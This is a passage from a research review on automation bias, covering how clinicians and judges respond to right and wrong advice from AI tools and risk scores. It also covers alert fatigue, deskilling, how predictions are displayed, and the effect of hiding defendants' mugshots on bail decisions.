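Doctors may underuse chatbots too. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh in which 50 physicians worked through complex invented cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why access helped so little. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the chatbot poor questions.

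### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Advice | How often it was wrong | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Category for a mammogram | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46% of ratings correct |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Cancer risk in per cent | About half | Right next step in 45% of cases (early-stage) or 89% (advanced) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Chatbot's diagnosis | 3 of 6 | Average score of 73% instead of 85% |
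| Choudhury and colleagues | Chatbot's diagnosis and recommendation | 11 of 21 | Accepted 50% |
| Festor and colleagues | Drug and fluid doses | 2 of 6 | Stopped 83% |
| Küper and colleagues | Rating of a skin lesion | 5 of 24 | Kept a right answer in 86% of cases |

The measures in the last column differ, so we cannot use the table to rank the groups by how readily they followed wrong advice. But the gap between the mammogram readers and the intensive care physicians is too large for the difference in measures alone to explain.

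Specialist experience partly explains which doctors follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated it normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. However, the very experienced readers in the mammogram study were often misled. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and those with over five years in the field gained as much from it as newer colleagues. Experience may therefore make doctors less likely to follow an AI's advice without making them better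 at recognising its errors.

Wrong advice is also easier to resist when it is easy to check. An intensive care physician can immediately recognize an absurd dose, and an endoscopist can look again at a spot the software has highlighted. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors find things in images but has not improved their open-ended diagnosis, and notes that nobody has tested the idea directly. The mammogram study only partly fits this explanation. The readers could see the image, but the suggested category was a judgment about the whole image and gave them no particular spot to check.

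A risk score should be harder to check than any of these. A patient with a 30% risk of deteriorating may be stable at that moment, and a doctor at the bedside can't tell whether 30% was the right number. If ease of checking matters as much as Sánchez thinks, doctors and judges who trust a score will find its errors hard to catch.

Most of the error rates in the table are far higher than those of systems in clinical use, which makes the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. If a system were wrong in 5% of cases and readers' accuracy fell by 60 points in those cases, their overall accuracy would fall by only 3 points. But each error may be more dangerous when errors are rare. A radiologist who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one, whereas the participants in these experiments saw enough mistakes to become suspicious.

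The timing of the advice may also matter. The intensive care physicians and the dermatologists had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so they already had an answer to defend. The mammogram readers saw the suggestion while they were forming a view. None of these studies varied only the timing, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the studies.

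### Image readers in daily use

AI improved cancer detection in MASAI, a large Swedish trial whose results Sánchez reviews, although AI errors had done damage in the mammogram experiment. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Missed cancers would tend to appear between screening rounds, and cancers diagnosed in that interval were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76). Readers may still have followed some wrong prompts, but the benefits outweighed any such errors.

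*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second.

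This may be because radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or because they grew more prone to automation bias and stopped checking. The data don't show which, and the hospital also improved the software's interface over the same years. Mortality stayed about the same after the hospital introduced the AI, while each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled. This offers some reassurance that the change did no great harm, but only a minority of these patients have a clot, so a modest rise in diagnostic errors might not show up in the death rate.

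How often radiologists agreed with the AI was also a poor measure of how carefully they used it. Those who moved their cursor over only 8% of the alerts, a sign that they were examining few of them, agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. Those who moved it over 45% of the alerts also agreed with 81%, while those in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and the second examined its findings closely. Two radiologists can therefore override the AI equally often for opposite reasons, and so could two of New York City's judges.

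### Alerts on the ward

Sepsis and deterioration alerts are the closest medical equivalent of a pretrial risk score because they estimate the chance of something that may not have happened yet. Hospital staff may stop responding to them because of alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that are false or useless. This problem is barely examined in the experiments.

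Many alerts are false. When researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were correct and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, according to Sánchez. The newer model gives about six false alerts for every true one, but that ratio counts each hospital stay only once. When Tuttle and colleagues counted every prediction above the cut-off separately, only 4% were correct. If each of those predictions set off an alert, there would be 24 false alerts for every true one. Ignoring alerts can therefore be reasonable when so few are correct, but staff who get used to dismissing them may also dismiss a true one.

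Hospitals across England use NEWS2, a simpler points score based on vital signs, which also produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues in which staff using points scores had to assess 7.1 patients to find one who was really deteriorating, compared with 4.9 for staff using statistical models.

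An alert can also be correct but come too late. Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model on 198,494 patient visits and found that the warning time was modest and depended on which definition of sepsis they used. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics when the alert appears, she is likely to dismiss it, and researchers counting overrides would record that she ignored good advice.

### Do alerts help patients?

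Scott and colleagues tested an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, by switching it on at different sites in random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies, reports that the rate of early treatment was almost identical with and without the alert (39.0% and 38.9%). Neither the time to antibiotics nor the rate of shock changed materially. Clinicians may have ignored the alert or already recognised the patients it flagged.

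Observational studies of other sepsis alerts report much better results. One followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used an alert called TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. But this study compared quick responses with slow ones and included no patients without an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates it at serious risk of bias because how quickly clinicians respond is not random. They may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. They may also respond faster to the most obviously ill patients, which would make the alert look less effective than it is.

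The same review describes a study of another sepsis model. After the hospital introduced the model, mortality was 17% lower than expected from the earlier trend. The researchers adjusted for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were. But because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other improvements in sepsis care at the same time may have saved some of those lives.

Better evidence of a benefit comes from Stanford's deterioration alert, which prompts a patient's nurse and physician to confer. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above and just below the cut-off for an alert, much as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. The alert reduced escalations, such as transfers to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points. Earlier attention probably prevented some patients from getting worse, although the conversations may also have led staff to agree that some patients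 should not be moved. The result applies only to patients near the cut-off and may not hold for those with very high scores.

Stanford's alert gave two people a specific task, which may be why it worked when the septic shock alert did not. A trial of stroke software, described by Sánchez, is consistent with this. The software looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the whole team through a group message, and patients had the clot removed about 11 minutes sooner. But the three alerts differed from one another and were for different conditions, so only a trial that gave the same alert with and without a shared task could show that the task made the difference.

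### Losing the skill to do without it

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at working without it, an effect known as deskilling. That would make the AI harder to override and outages more dangerous. Sánchez searched for studies of deskilling in August 2026 and found only one that measured it directly.

In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

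A loss of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. But the trial was not randomised, so the patients whom doctors examined without the AI may have been healthier once the AI was available for others, and the season or another change at the clinics might explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which might be much easier to reverse.

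Deskilling also has to be weighed against the AI's benefit when it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 14 and 9 percentage points. If using the AI lowers that share by 6 points whenever it is off, a clinic would still find adenomas in more colonoscopies overall as long as it used the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of them. This estimate is rough because the trials took place elsewhere and started from different detection rates.

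The colonoscopy result may not carry over to risk scores. An endoscopist practises one visual skill thousands of times, while a ward nurse notices deterioration through many signs and still has to take the vital signs used to calculate the score. The risk may be greater for new staff, who could learn to wait for the alert before they learn to recognise a patient who is getting worse. Hospitals could check for this during software outages by comparing how quickly staff recognise sepsis on wards that have used an alert for years and on wards that have never had one.

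## Does it matter how the prediction is shown?

A court or hospital can rarely make a ready-made tool more accurate, but it can often choose how to show the output. A good display would lead people to reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. This is difficult because anything that makes people more suspicious of a tool tends to make them reject more of both. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of every 100 cases and a doctor always follows it. A warning that leads her to reject one recommendation in ten at random would prevent one mistake and cause nine. An experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong advice to show whether a display helps.

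### Number, category or recommendation

When a tool shows a number, such as a 23% chance of missing court, the judge must decide whether that is high and what to do about it. A category specifies whether the risk counts as high but usually hides the probability. A recommendation specifies what to do but can hide both the probability and the policy choice behind the cutoff.

An outcome can be labeled "high risk" and still be unlikely. Suppose 3% of released defendants are arrested for a violent crime before trial, and the rate in the riskiest group is four times as high, or 12%. That group's risk is high compared with other defendants', but 88% of its members will not be arrested for a violent crime before trial. A judge who takes "high" to mean "more likely than not" will think the risk is several times greater than it is.

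Showing the rate next to the score would prevent that misreading. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with court professionals that used such displays. A bar graph or table gave the share of past offenders at each score from 0 to 14 who had been rearrested within three years, with the current offender's score highlighted. The reader could see both the probability of rearrest and how it compared with other people's. The figure still describes a group of people with the same score, and the individual may be more or less dangerous than the group.

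Labels can influence experts even when they can also see the number. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI showed its confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings the AI had scored at 55–59% and 48% of those it had scored at 60–65%.

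The triangle does not explain all of that jump, since findings with higher confidence are more likely to be real. After adjusting for confidence, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the cutoff. The jump was 11 points for radiologists who had made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. They almost never changed their diagnoses afterwards, so the triangle can explain little of their jump. Subtracting those 11 points from the 24 leaves roughly 13 points as the triangle's effect on the other radiologists. The triangle added no information to the percentage, so it could not have helped anyone tell correct flags from incorrect ones.

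Changing the format of the number seems to matter less. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) gave 298 US judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers an invented case with a risk level and either a single probability or a range. They report that showing a range, which better reflects the uncertainty in the prediction, did not affect the participants' appraisals of the risk.

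Surveys offer less evidence on adding a recommendation to a score. In a student project by Reuter, 122 court professionals read cases with or without a risk score and a guideline for using it, and neither affected their confidence in their release decisions. But a recommendation can change a decision without changing confidence, and Kentucky's did change decisions. Surveys like these cannot show whether a format makes people better at rejecting wrong advice, because the defendants are invented and there is no real outcome to check the advice against.

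### Chance of failure or chance of success

A defendant with a 26% chance of being violent has a 74% chance of not being violent. Ruback and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John in which people more often chose to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital when the risk was stated the first way. They also cite research in which "1 in 10" seemed riskier than "10 percent", perhaps because readers pictured the one person. If judges respond in the same way, the office that writes the form could make them stricter or more lenient without changing the predictions.

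Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, looked for these effects in 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The invented cases presented the risk in terms of either success or failure, and as either a probability or a frequency. Neither choice affected recommendations for release with or without conditions, either overall or by the defendant's race.

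This result is more relevant to bail than the one on psychiatric commitment, but participants chose only between two kinds of release, and framing may matter more when the alternative is jail. Zottola and colleagues did find that participants were more likely to recommend conditions for high-risk than for low-risk defendants when the defendants were White, but not when they were Black.

If framing affects decisions, we have no reason to expect it to do so mainly when the advice is wrong. Writing "74% likely to succeed" would make release more attractive for every defendant with that score, including those who will go on to offend. A form that gives the chances of both success and failure at least avoids favouring one side.

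### Judging before seeing the advice

If a judge or doctor writes down her own answer before seeing the algorithm's, she can compare the two. She may notice a conflict she would otherwise have missed, but she may also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this with the veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the X-ray and the AI's output together, while eight made a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it. In September 2026, Yan published a larger experiment with trainee teachers in China, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Six of the AI recommendations were sound and six contained a planted error. Of the 240 people who enrolled, the main analysis included 148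 in the two groups with AI advice.

| Share of final answers that were correct | Saw the advice first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologists, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Trainee teachers, advice right | 66% | 65% |
| Trainee teachers, advice wrong | 37% | 54% |

The radiologists' figures cover only findings on which experts seldom disagree, where it is clearest whether the AI was wrong. Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell by about 2 points when it was right and rose by about 4 when it was wrong. At those rates, judging first would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and it was 94% accurate across all findings. Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who judged first,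 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trainee teachers gained much more. Judging first cut the share who copied both parts of a wrong recommendation from 47% to 26%. The loss of accuracy when the advice was right was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a loss of about 12 points. If a tool were wrong in 10% of cases, judging first would raise overall accuracy by about 0.7 points on the observed figures, but would lower it by about 9 points if the loss on right advice were 12 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judging first protects against wrong advice, but not that it preserves accuracy when the advice is right.

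The groups in Yan's experiment differed in more than the order of advice and judgment. The trainees who saw the advice first had to reread the scenario before giving a final answer, without seeing the recommendation again. Those who judged first gave their final answer straight after reading the recommendation. Yan did not measure whether the benefit came from closer attention to the scenario or from attachment to a first answer.

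The radiologists who judged first did seem attached to their answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, and only about 5% of those that had conflicted with it. When their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than radiologists who had seen the AI's output from the start. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, perhaps because radiologists who had already reached a diagnosis spent little time considering the AI's.

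### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation could help a doctor reject wrong advice by showing that the algorithm relied on something irrelevant. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most affected the algorithm's output. If the heatmap for a diagnosis of pneumonia highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor has a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

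In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital clinicians, who assessed invented patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for instance treated old age as a sign of pneumonia, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not reliably reduce acceptance of right or wrong advice, even though the biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

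In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 40 radiographers and 54 students. Participants said whether there was an injury, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. They could change their answer each time. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations.

| Share of answers that were correct | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
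|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not help when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, most of the drop in accuracy came before participants saw its diagnosis. On examinations with a real injury, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after the heatmap, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. Students' accuracy fell by almost 10 points when the AI was wrong, compared with about 4 for qualified radiographers. These figures are only a rough guide because each participant saw three examinations and over 40% used a mobile phone. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so we can't tell from this experiment how accurate they would have been with the diagnosis alone.

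The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which heatmaps added little to the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

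Studies that report a benefit don't always test what happens when the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was correct. Any explanation that made people trust the advice more would have raised accuracy in that study, even if it also made them more likely to follow the system's mistakes.

Explanations of risk scores may work differently from heatmaps, which only approximate a complicated calculation, whereas a list of the points behind a PSA score shows the exact calculation. A judge could use that list to catch a conviction recorded in error, or to see that the score already includes old convictions and avoid counting them twice. But she might also give those convictions extra weight because the list has just reminded her of them. The experiments on images cannot show which is more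 likely.

### Confidence cues

Advice could also come with a signal of how much to trust it in each case, but a model's own confidence can be a poor signal. In the radiography study, the AI classified one injured patient's X-ray as normal with 99.3% confidence.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues used other models to check the advice. The trial built on their earlier one in Pakistan, in which planted errors had lowered physicians' scores. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to the trial's registration, the physicians needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

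One group of physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and was meant to give the physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a red, amber or green traffic light, both based on the average rating by three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers against an expert rubric. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

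The interval excludes zero but includes effects too small to matter much. The 7.6 points are an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the cues reduced acceptance of wrong advice only. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. But a favourable light could also have encouraged physicians to accept correct recommendations they would have doubted. Either effect would be welcome, but only the first would reduce automation bias. The trial also tested the two cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing.

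The traffic light is in principle the most promising of these cues because, unlike a general warning, it can distinguish one case from another. It would be less useful if the models checking the advice made the same errors. Researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other models may catch a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. Courts would face the same problem if they used a second risk score to check the first, since most pretrial tools rely on similar criminal records. Two scores could agree because both included the same mistaken conviction.

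### Written warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* requires a written caution when a judge receives a COMPAS score at sentencing. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such a caution on 878 US laypeople with jury experience. Participants received information on fifty past defendants and machine predictions of whether each would reoffend. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

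The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions to grant bail. They also did not make participants better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer language did not help, and neither did telling participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. The result was the same when participants saw the prediction before making any decision.

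Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tested a much stronger intervention, in which they gave participants feedback on their decisions, paid them for being right and added strong graphic warnings. Participants followed the advice less, but the drop was larger when the advice was closer to the truth.

A warning that applies to every prediction doesn't help a judge identify which ones to doubt. She could trust them all a little less, but unless she has another way to spot errors, she will also give less weight to good advice. Trained judges might be able to spot errors, and might take a caution from their own supreme court more seriously than laypeople do. But they also read the same caution in case after case, which could make it easier to ignore.

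### Advice aimed at the cases people find hard

A designer can change when a recommendation appears and what it recommends, rather than how it looks. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. Each participant decided which of 25 invented applicants to hire. Participants were told only which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type.

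Participants also knew that every engineer was good, so they didn't need advice about engineers. They were much less sure about applicants for sales jobs, 60% of whom were good, and communications jobs, 40% of whom were good. An algorithm choosing alone would recommend hiring everyone with personality type E, because at least half of them were good when engineers were included. Most of the other type E applicants were bad, so advice against hiring type E was more useful to a person who would ignore it for engineers.

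McLaughlin and Spiess compared four algorithms, two of which gave no advice for two other personality types, B and C.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| What the algorithm would do alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but no advice on types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best advice for applicants who are not engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
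| The same, but no advice on types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The algorithm would have been right 76% of the time by itself, so people with the best-designed advice did better than both the algorithm and people working without it. They also overrode the algorithm more often. People followed the worst of the four designs most often, so a hospital that judged a tool by how often staff followed it would have picked that one.

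Most of the gain came from aiming the advice at the applicants people were unsure about. Withholding advice on types B and C was associated with 2.6 more points in one comparison and 1.5 fewer in the other, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that people rejected wrong advice selectively, because they knew that advice against hiring an engineer was wrong. However, in a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, cited by McLaughlin and Spiess, people relied more on the advice they received when the system withheld some of it. That would help if the remaining advice were better, but it could also make people more likely to accept its errors.

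The game made this kind of design unusually easy. Participants could see how the algorithm turned personality types into recommendations, and the researchers had screened out people who misunderstood how job and personality determined whether an applicant was good. The researchers also knew which applicants were good, so they could identify where people needed help. A court would find it much harder to identify the cases judges get wrong because of the selective labels problem.

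A court would also have to trust judges to override advice that the designers know is wrong for some defendants. In the game, a participant who hired an engineer against the advice risked only a $2 bonus. A judge who released someone against advice to detain would risk blame, so withholding advice in doubtful cases may be safer in court.

### What a designer could defend today

A designer could defend showing the probability next to the category, along with the chance that the outcome will not happen. Nobody has shown that this improves decisions, but it makes "high risk" harder to misread, and the court experiments found no sign that it would do harm. The designer should have a good reason for adding a red symbol or a recommendation, since either can change decisions without adding information about risk.

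Asking for a provisional judgment first is reasonable when the advice is often wrong or when following a wrong recommendation would be especially harmful. A judge could enter a provisional bail decision before seeing the score, though she might then be reluctant to change her mind because the court would have a record of it. Many hospital alerts have to come before any judgment, because their purpose is to draw attention to a patient nobody was worried about. The hospital could still ask the nurse to assess the patient before showing the score that set off the alert.

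A court or hospital should not rely on heatmaps or written warnings to stop people following wrong advice, though they may serve other purposes, such as informing a defendant of a tool's limits. There is better evidence for cues that identify doubtful cases, but so far it comes from a single trial with chatbots. Advice aimed at hard cases has worked in a game, and a hospital could try it more easily than a court because it can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease.

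Researchers have tested very little of this on sitting judges. Kentucky's law shows how real judges responded to a recommendation, but the court experiments on format and framing used written cases and mixed groups of professionals. Ruback and colleagues' 200 participants included 24 judges. Judges made up about 10% of Reuter's sample and 8.3% of the 146 people in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, or around 12 in each. A sample of a dozen judges is too small to detect an effect as small as the PSA's in Dane County. The experiments described here on order, heatmaps, confidence cues, warnings and selective advice used clinicians, students, trainee teachers or laypeople.

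A court could test different displays on its own judges without giving anyone false advice. It could use odd and even case numbers, as the Dane County trial did, to determine which of two versions of the printout a judge receives. The scores would be equally accurate in both versions, so any consistent difference in decisions would come from the presentation.

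## What would hiding irrelevant cues such as mugshots change?

If judges cannot ignore a misleading cue, a court could hide it from them. This is worth doing when the cue influences decisions but does little to predict risk. In bail decisions, the best-studied such cue is the defendant's face.

### What a model learned from mugshots

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to predict judges' decisions from mugshots, using 51,751 arrests between 2017 and early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. One model received recorded facts such as the charge, earlier convictions, age and sex. Another received only the mugshot. Both predicted whether the judge would jail the defendant, not what the defendant would do if released. The main results come from 9,604 arrests of people who were not in the training data.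 Judges jailed the defendant in 23% of those arrests.

The mugshot model had an AUC of 0.625 for telling jailed defendants from released ones, and the two models combined had 0.78. Chance would give 0.5, so the mugshot alone achieved 0.125 of the combined models' 0.28 improvement over chance, or 45%. The mugshot alone explained 3% of the variation in decisions (R²) and the combined models explained 11%, which puts the mugshot's share at 27%. The face therefore accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of what the combined models could predict, but those models left 89% of the variation in decisions unexplained.

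The differences between defendants were still large. The model used defendants' faces to predict their chance of being jailed, and judges jailed the quarter with the highest predictions 20 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was only 5 points.

Some of what the model detected was obvious, such as a person's sex, which a photograph usually shows. Judges jailed men about 10 percentage points more often than women. Online workers also rated the photographs for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, traits that earlier research had linked to how people treat one another. Together with age, sex and race, these ratings explained only 22% of the variation in the mugshot model's predictions. Controlling for all of these, and for people's guesses about whom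 the judge would jail, weakened the link between the model's predictions and judges' decisions by only about 11%.

### Grooming and heavy faces

To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated synthetic faces and altered them step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. For one face, the prediction rose from 13% to 41%. They showed 54 people 50 pairs of such faces, asked which of the two the model gave the higher chance of jail, and told them the right answer each time. The participants were right about half the time at first and about two thirds of the time after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

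The researchers then repeated the exercise with pairs matched on grooming. This time about 22% of the comments described a wider, fuller or heavier face. Other people rated the real mugshots for grooming and heaviness of face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter.

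The evidence is weaker for grooming than for heavy faces. With controls for the other traits, the link between grooming and judges' decisions roughly halved and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the link for heavy faces barely changed. Together, the known traits and these two new ones still left about 73% of the variation in the mugshot model's predictions unexplained.

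### Does the face predict misconduct?

Ludwig and Mullainathan found that among released defendants, those whose faces the model associated with jail were also rearrested more often. Judges might therefore have been using the face as a rough sign of risk, though the researchers do not claim that a face reveals criminality. The question is whether judges gave the face more weight than it deserved.

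The researchers compared how strongly judges responded to a defendant's face with how strongly they responded to predicted rearrest. If judges were using the face only as a sign of risk, rearrest rates would have had to differ by about 23 percentage points between the quarter of defendants whose faces made jail look most likely and the quarter whose faces made it look least likely. The figures for released defendants imply a difference of about 13 points, so judges gave the face nearly twice the weight it deserved relative to other signs of risk.

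The right weight on the face was not necessarily zero. If judges react too little to risk in general, as Rambachan found for some of New York's judges, this comparison exaggerates their overreaction to the face. The selective labels problem also applies here, but the face's link with rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones to justify the judges' decisions. The researchers find that implausible and tentatively conclude that the judges were making errors. Police may also be quicker to arrest people who look a certain way, in which case the face predicts crime less well than it predicts arrest.

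### The judges always saw the defendant

Ludwig and Mullainathan did not test hiding photographs from judges. They used the mugshot as a stand-in for how the defendant looked in court a day or two later, so removing the photograph from a file might change nothing. Judges also had information that the models lacked, including the police account of the arrest, which may have mentioned that a dishevelled defendant was drunk or sleeping rough. The links between appearance and judges' decisions remained after controlling for drug charges and for how mentally ill or poor the person looked in the photograph, but a photograph is a weak measure of mental illness or poverty.

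Money could also explain part of the result. The study counted defendants as released if they left without paying or posted cash bail within three days. If a judge set the same bail for two people and only one could pay, the data would show the judge jailing the other. That person might also look less groomed, so appearance could seem to have influenced the judge even if it hadn't.

A small experiment supports the idea that appearance itself affects jailing decisions. Online participants decided whether to jail defendants based on invented criminal records and synthetic mugshots that the researchers had randomly altered. When the records were the same, participants were more likely to jail people with less groomed or less heavy faces. The effect was modest, equivalent to moving a defendant up 4 to 6 percentile points in predicted risk.

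### The case for masking

The PSA doesn't use the defendant's face, and a court can print its scores on a page without a photograph. A judge who decided from that page alone could not be swayed by details of a mugshot, such as a haircut. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, hiding the photograph removes part of the noise, ε, and leaves the recorded facts, X, unchanged. Unlike a written warning, it doesn't require the judge to notice and correct her own reaction.

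Hiding irrelevant cues makes treatment more equal, but it does not determine how harsh the treatment will be. Suppose a judge sees 100 tidy and 100 scruffy defendants with identical records and risks, and jails 20 of the tidy ones and 30 of the scruffy ones. If she can't see what they look like, she can be expected to jail both groups at the same rate. That rate might be 25%, but if she assumes a typical defendant is scruffy, it might be 30%, and she would jail 60 people instead of 50. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, raise the same concern about hiding race, because decision-makers may assume that everyone belongs to the disadvantaged group.

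Removing the mugshot from a file also doesn't hide the defendant's face if the judge then sees the defendant in person. Mecklenburg County had adopted the PSA in 2014, so the judges in the mugshot study probably had a score that ignored the face, yet faces still predicted their decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) cites similar evidence from hiring that anonymous applications can get women and minority candidates more interviews, but that the benefit disappears at the interview itself.

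Some judges already decide without seeing the defendant, including those in the Utah trial and most of those Angelova and colleagues studied. Many of the judges in the Angelova study still did worse than the algorithm, and some reacted to cues such as a missing telephone number or an unrelated recent crime. Hiding the defendant's face would not have prevented those mistakes.

Hiding these cues can also remove information that the judge has and the algorithm lacks. A mugshot that shows a haircut may also show a gang tattoo, and a judge who sees a defendant in person may notice confusion or an injury that calls for treatment instead of jail.

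### Race-blind charging

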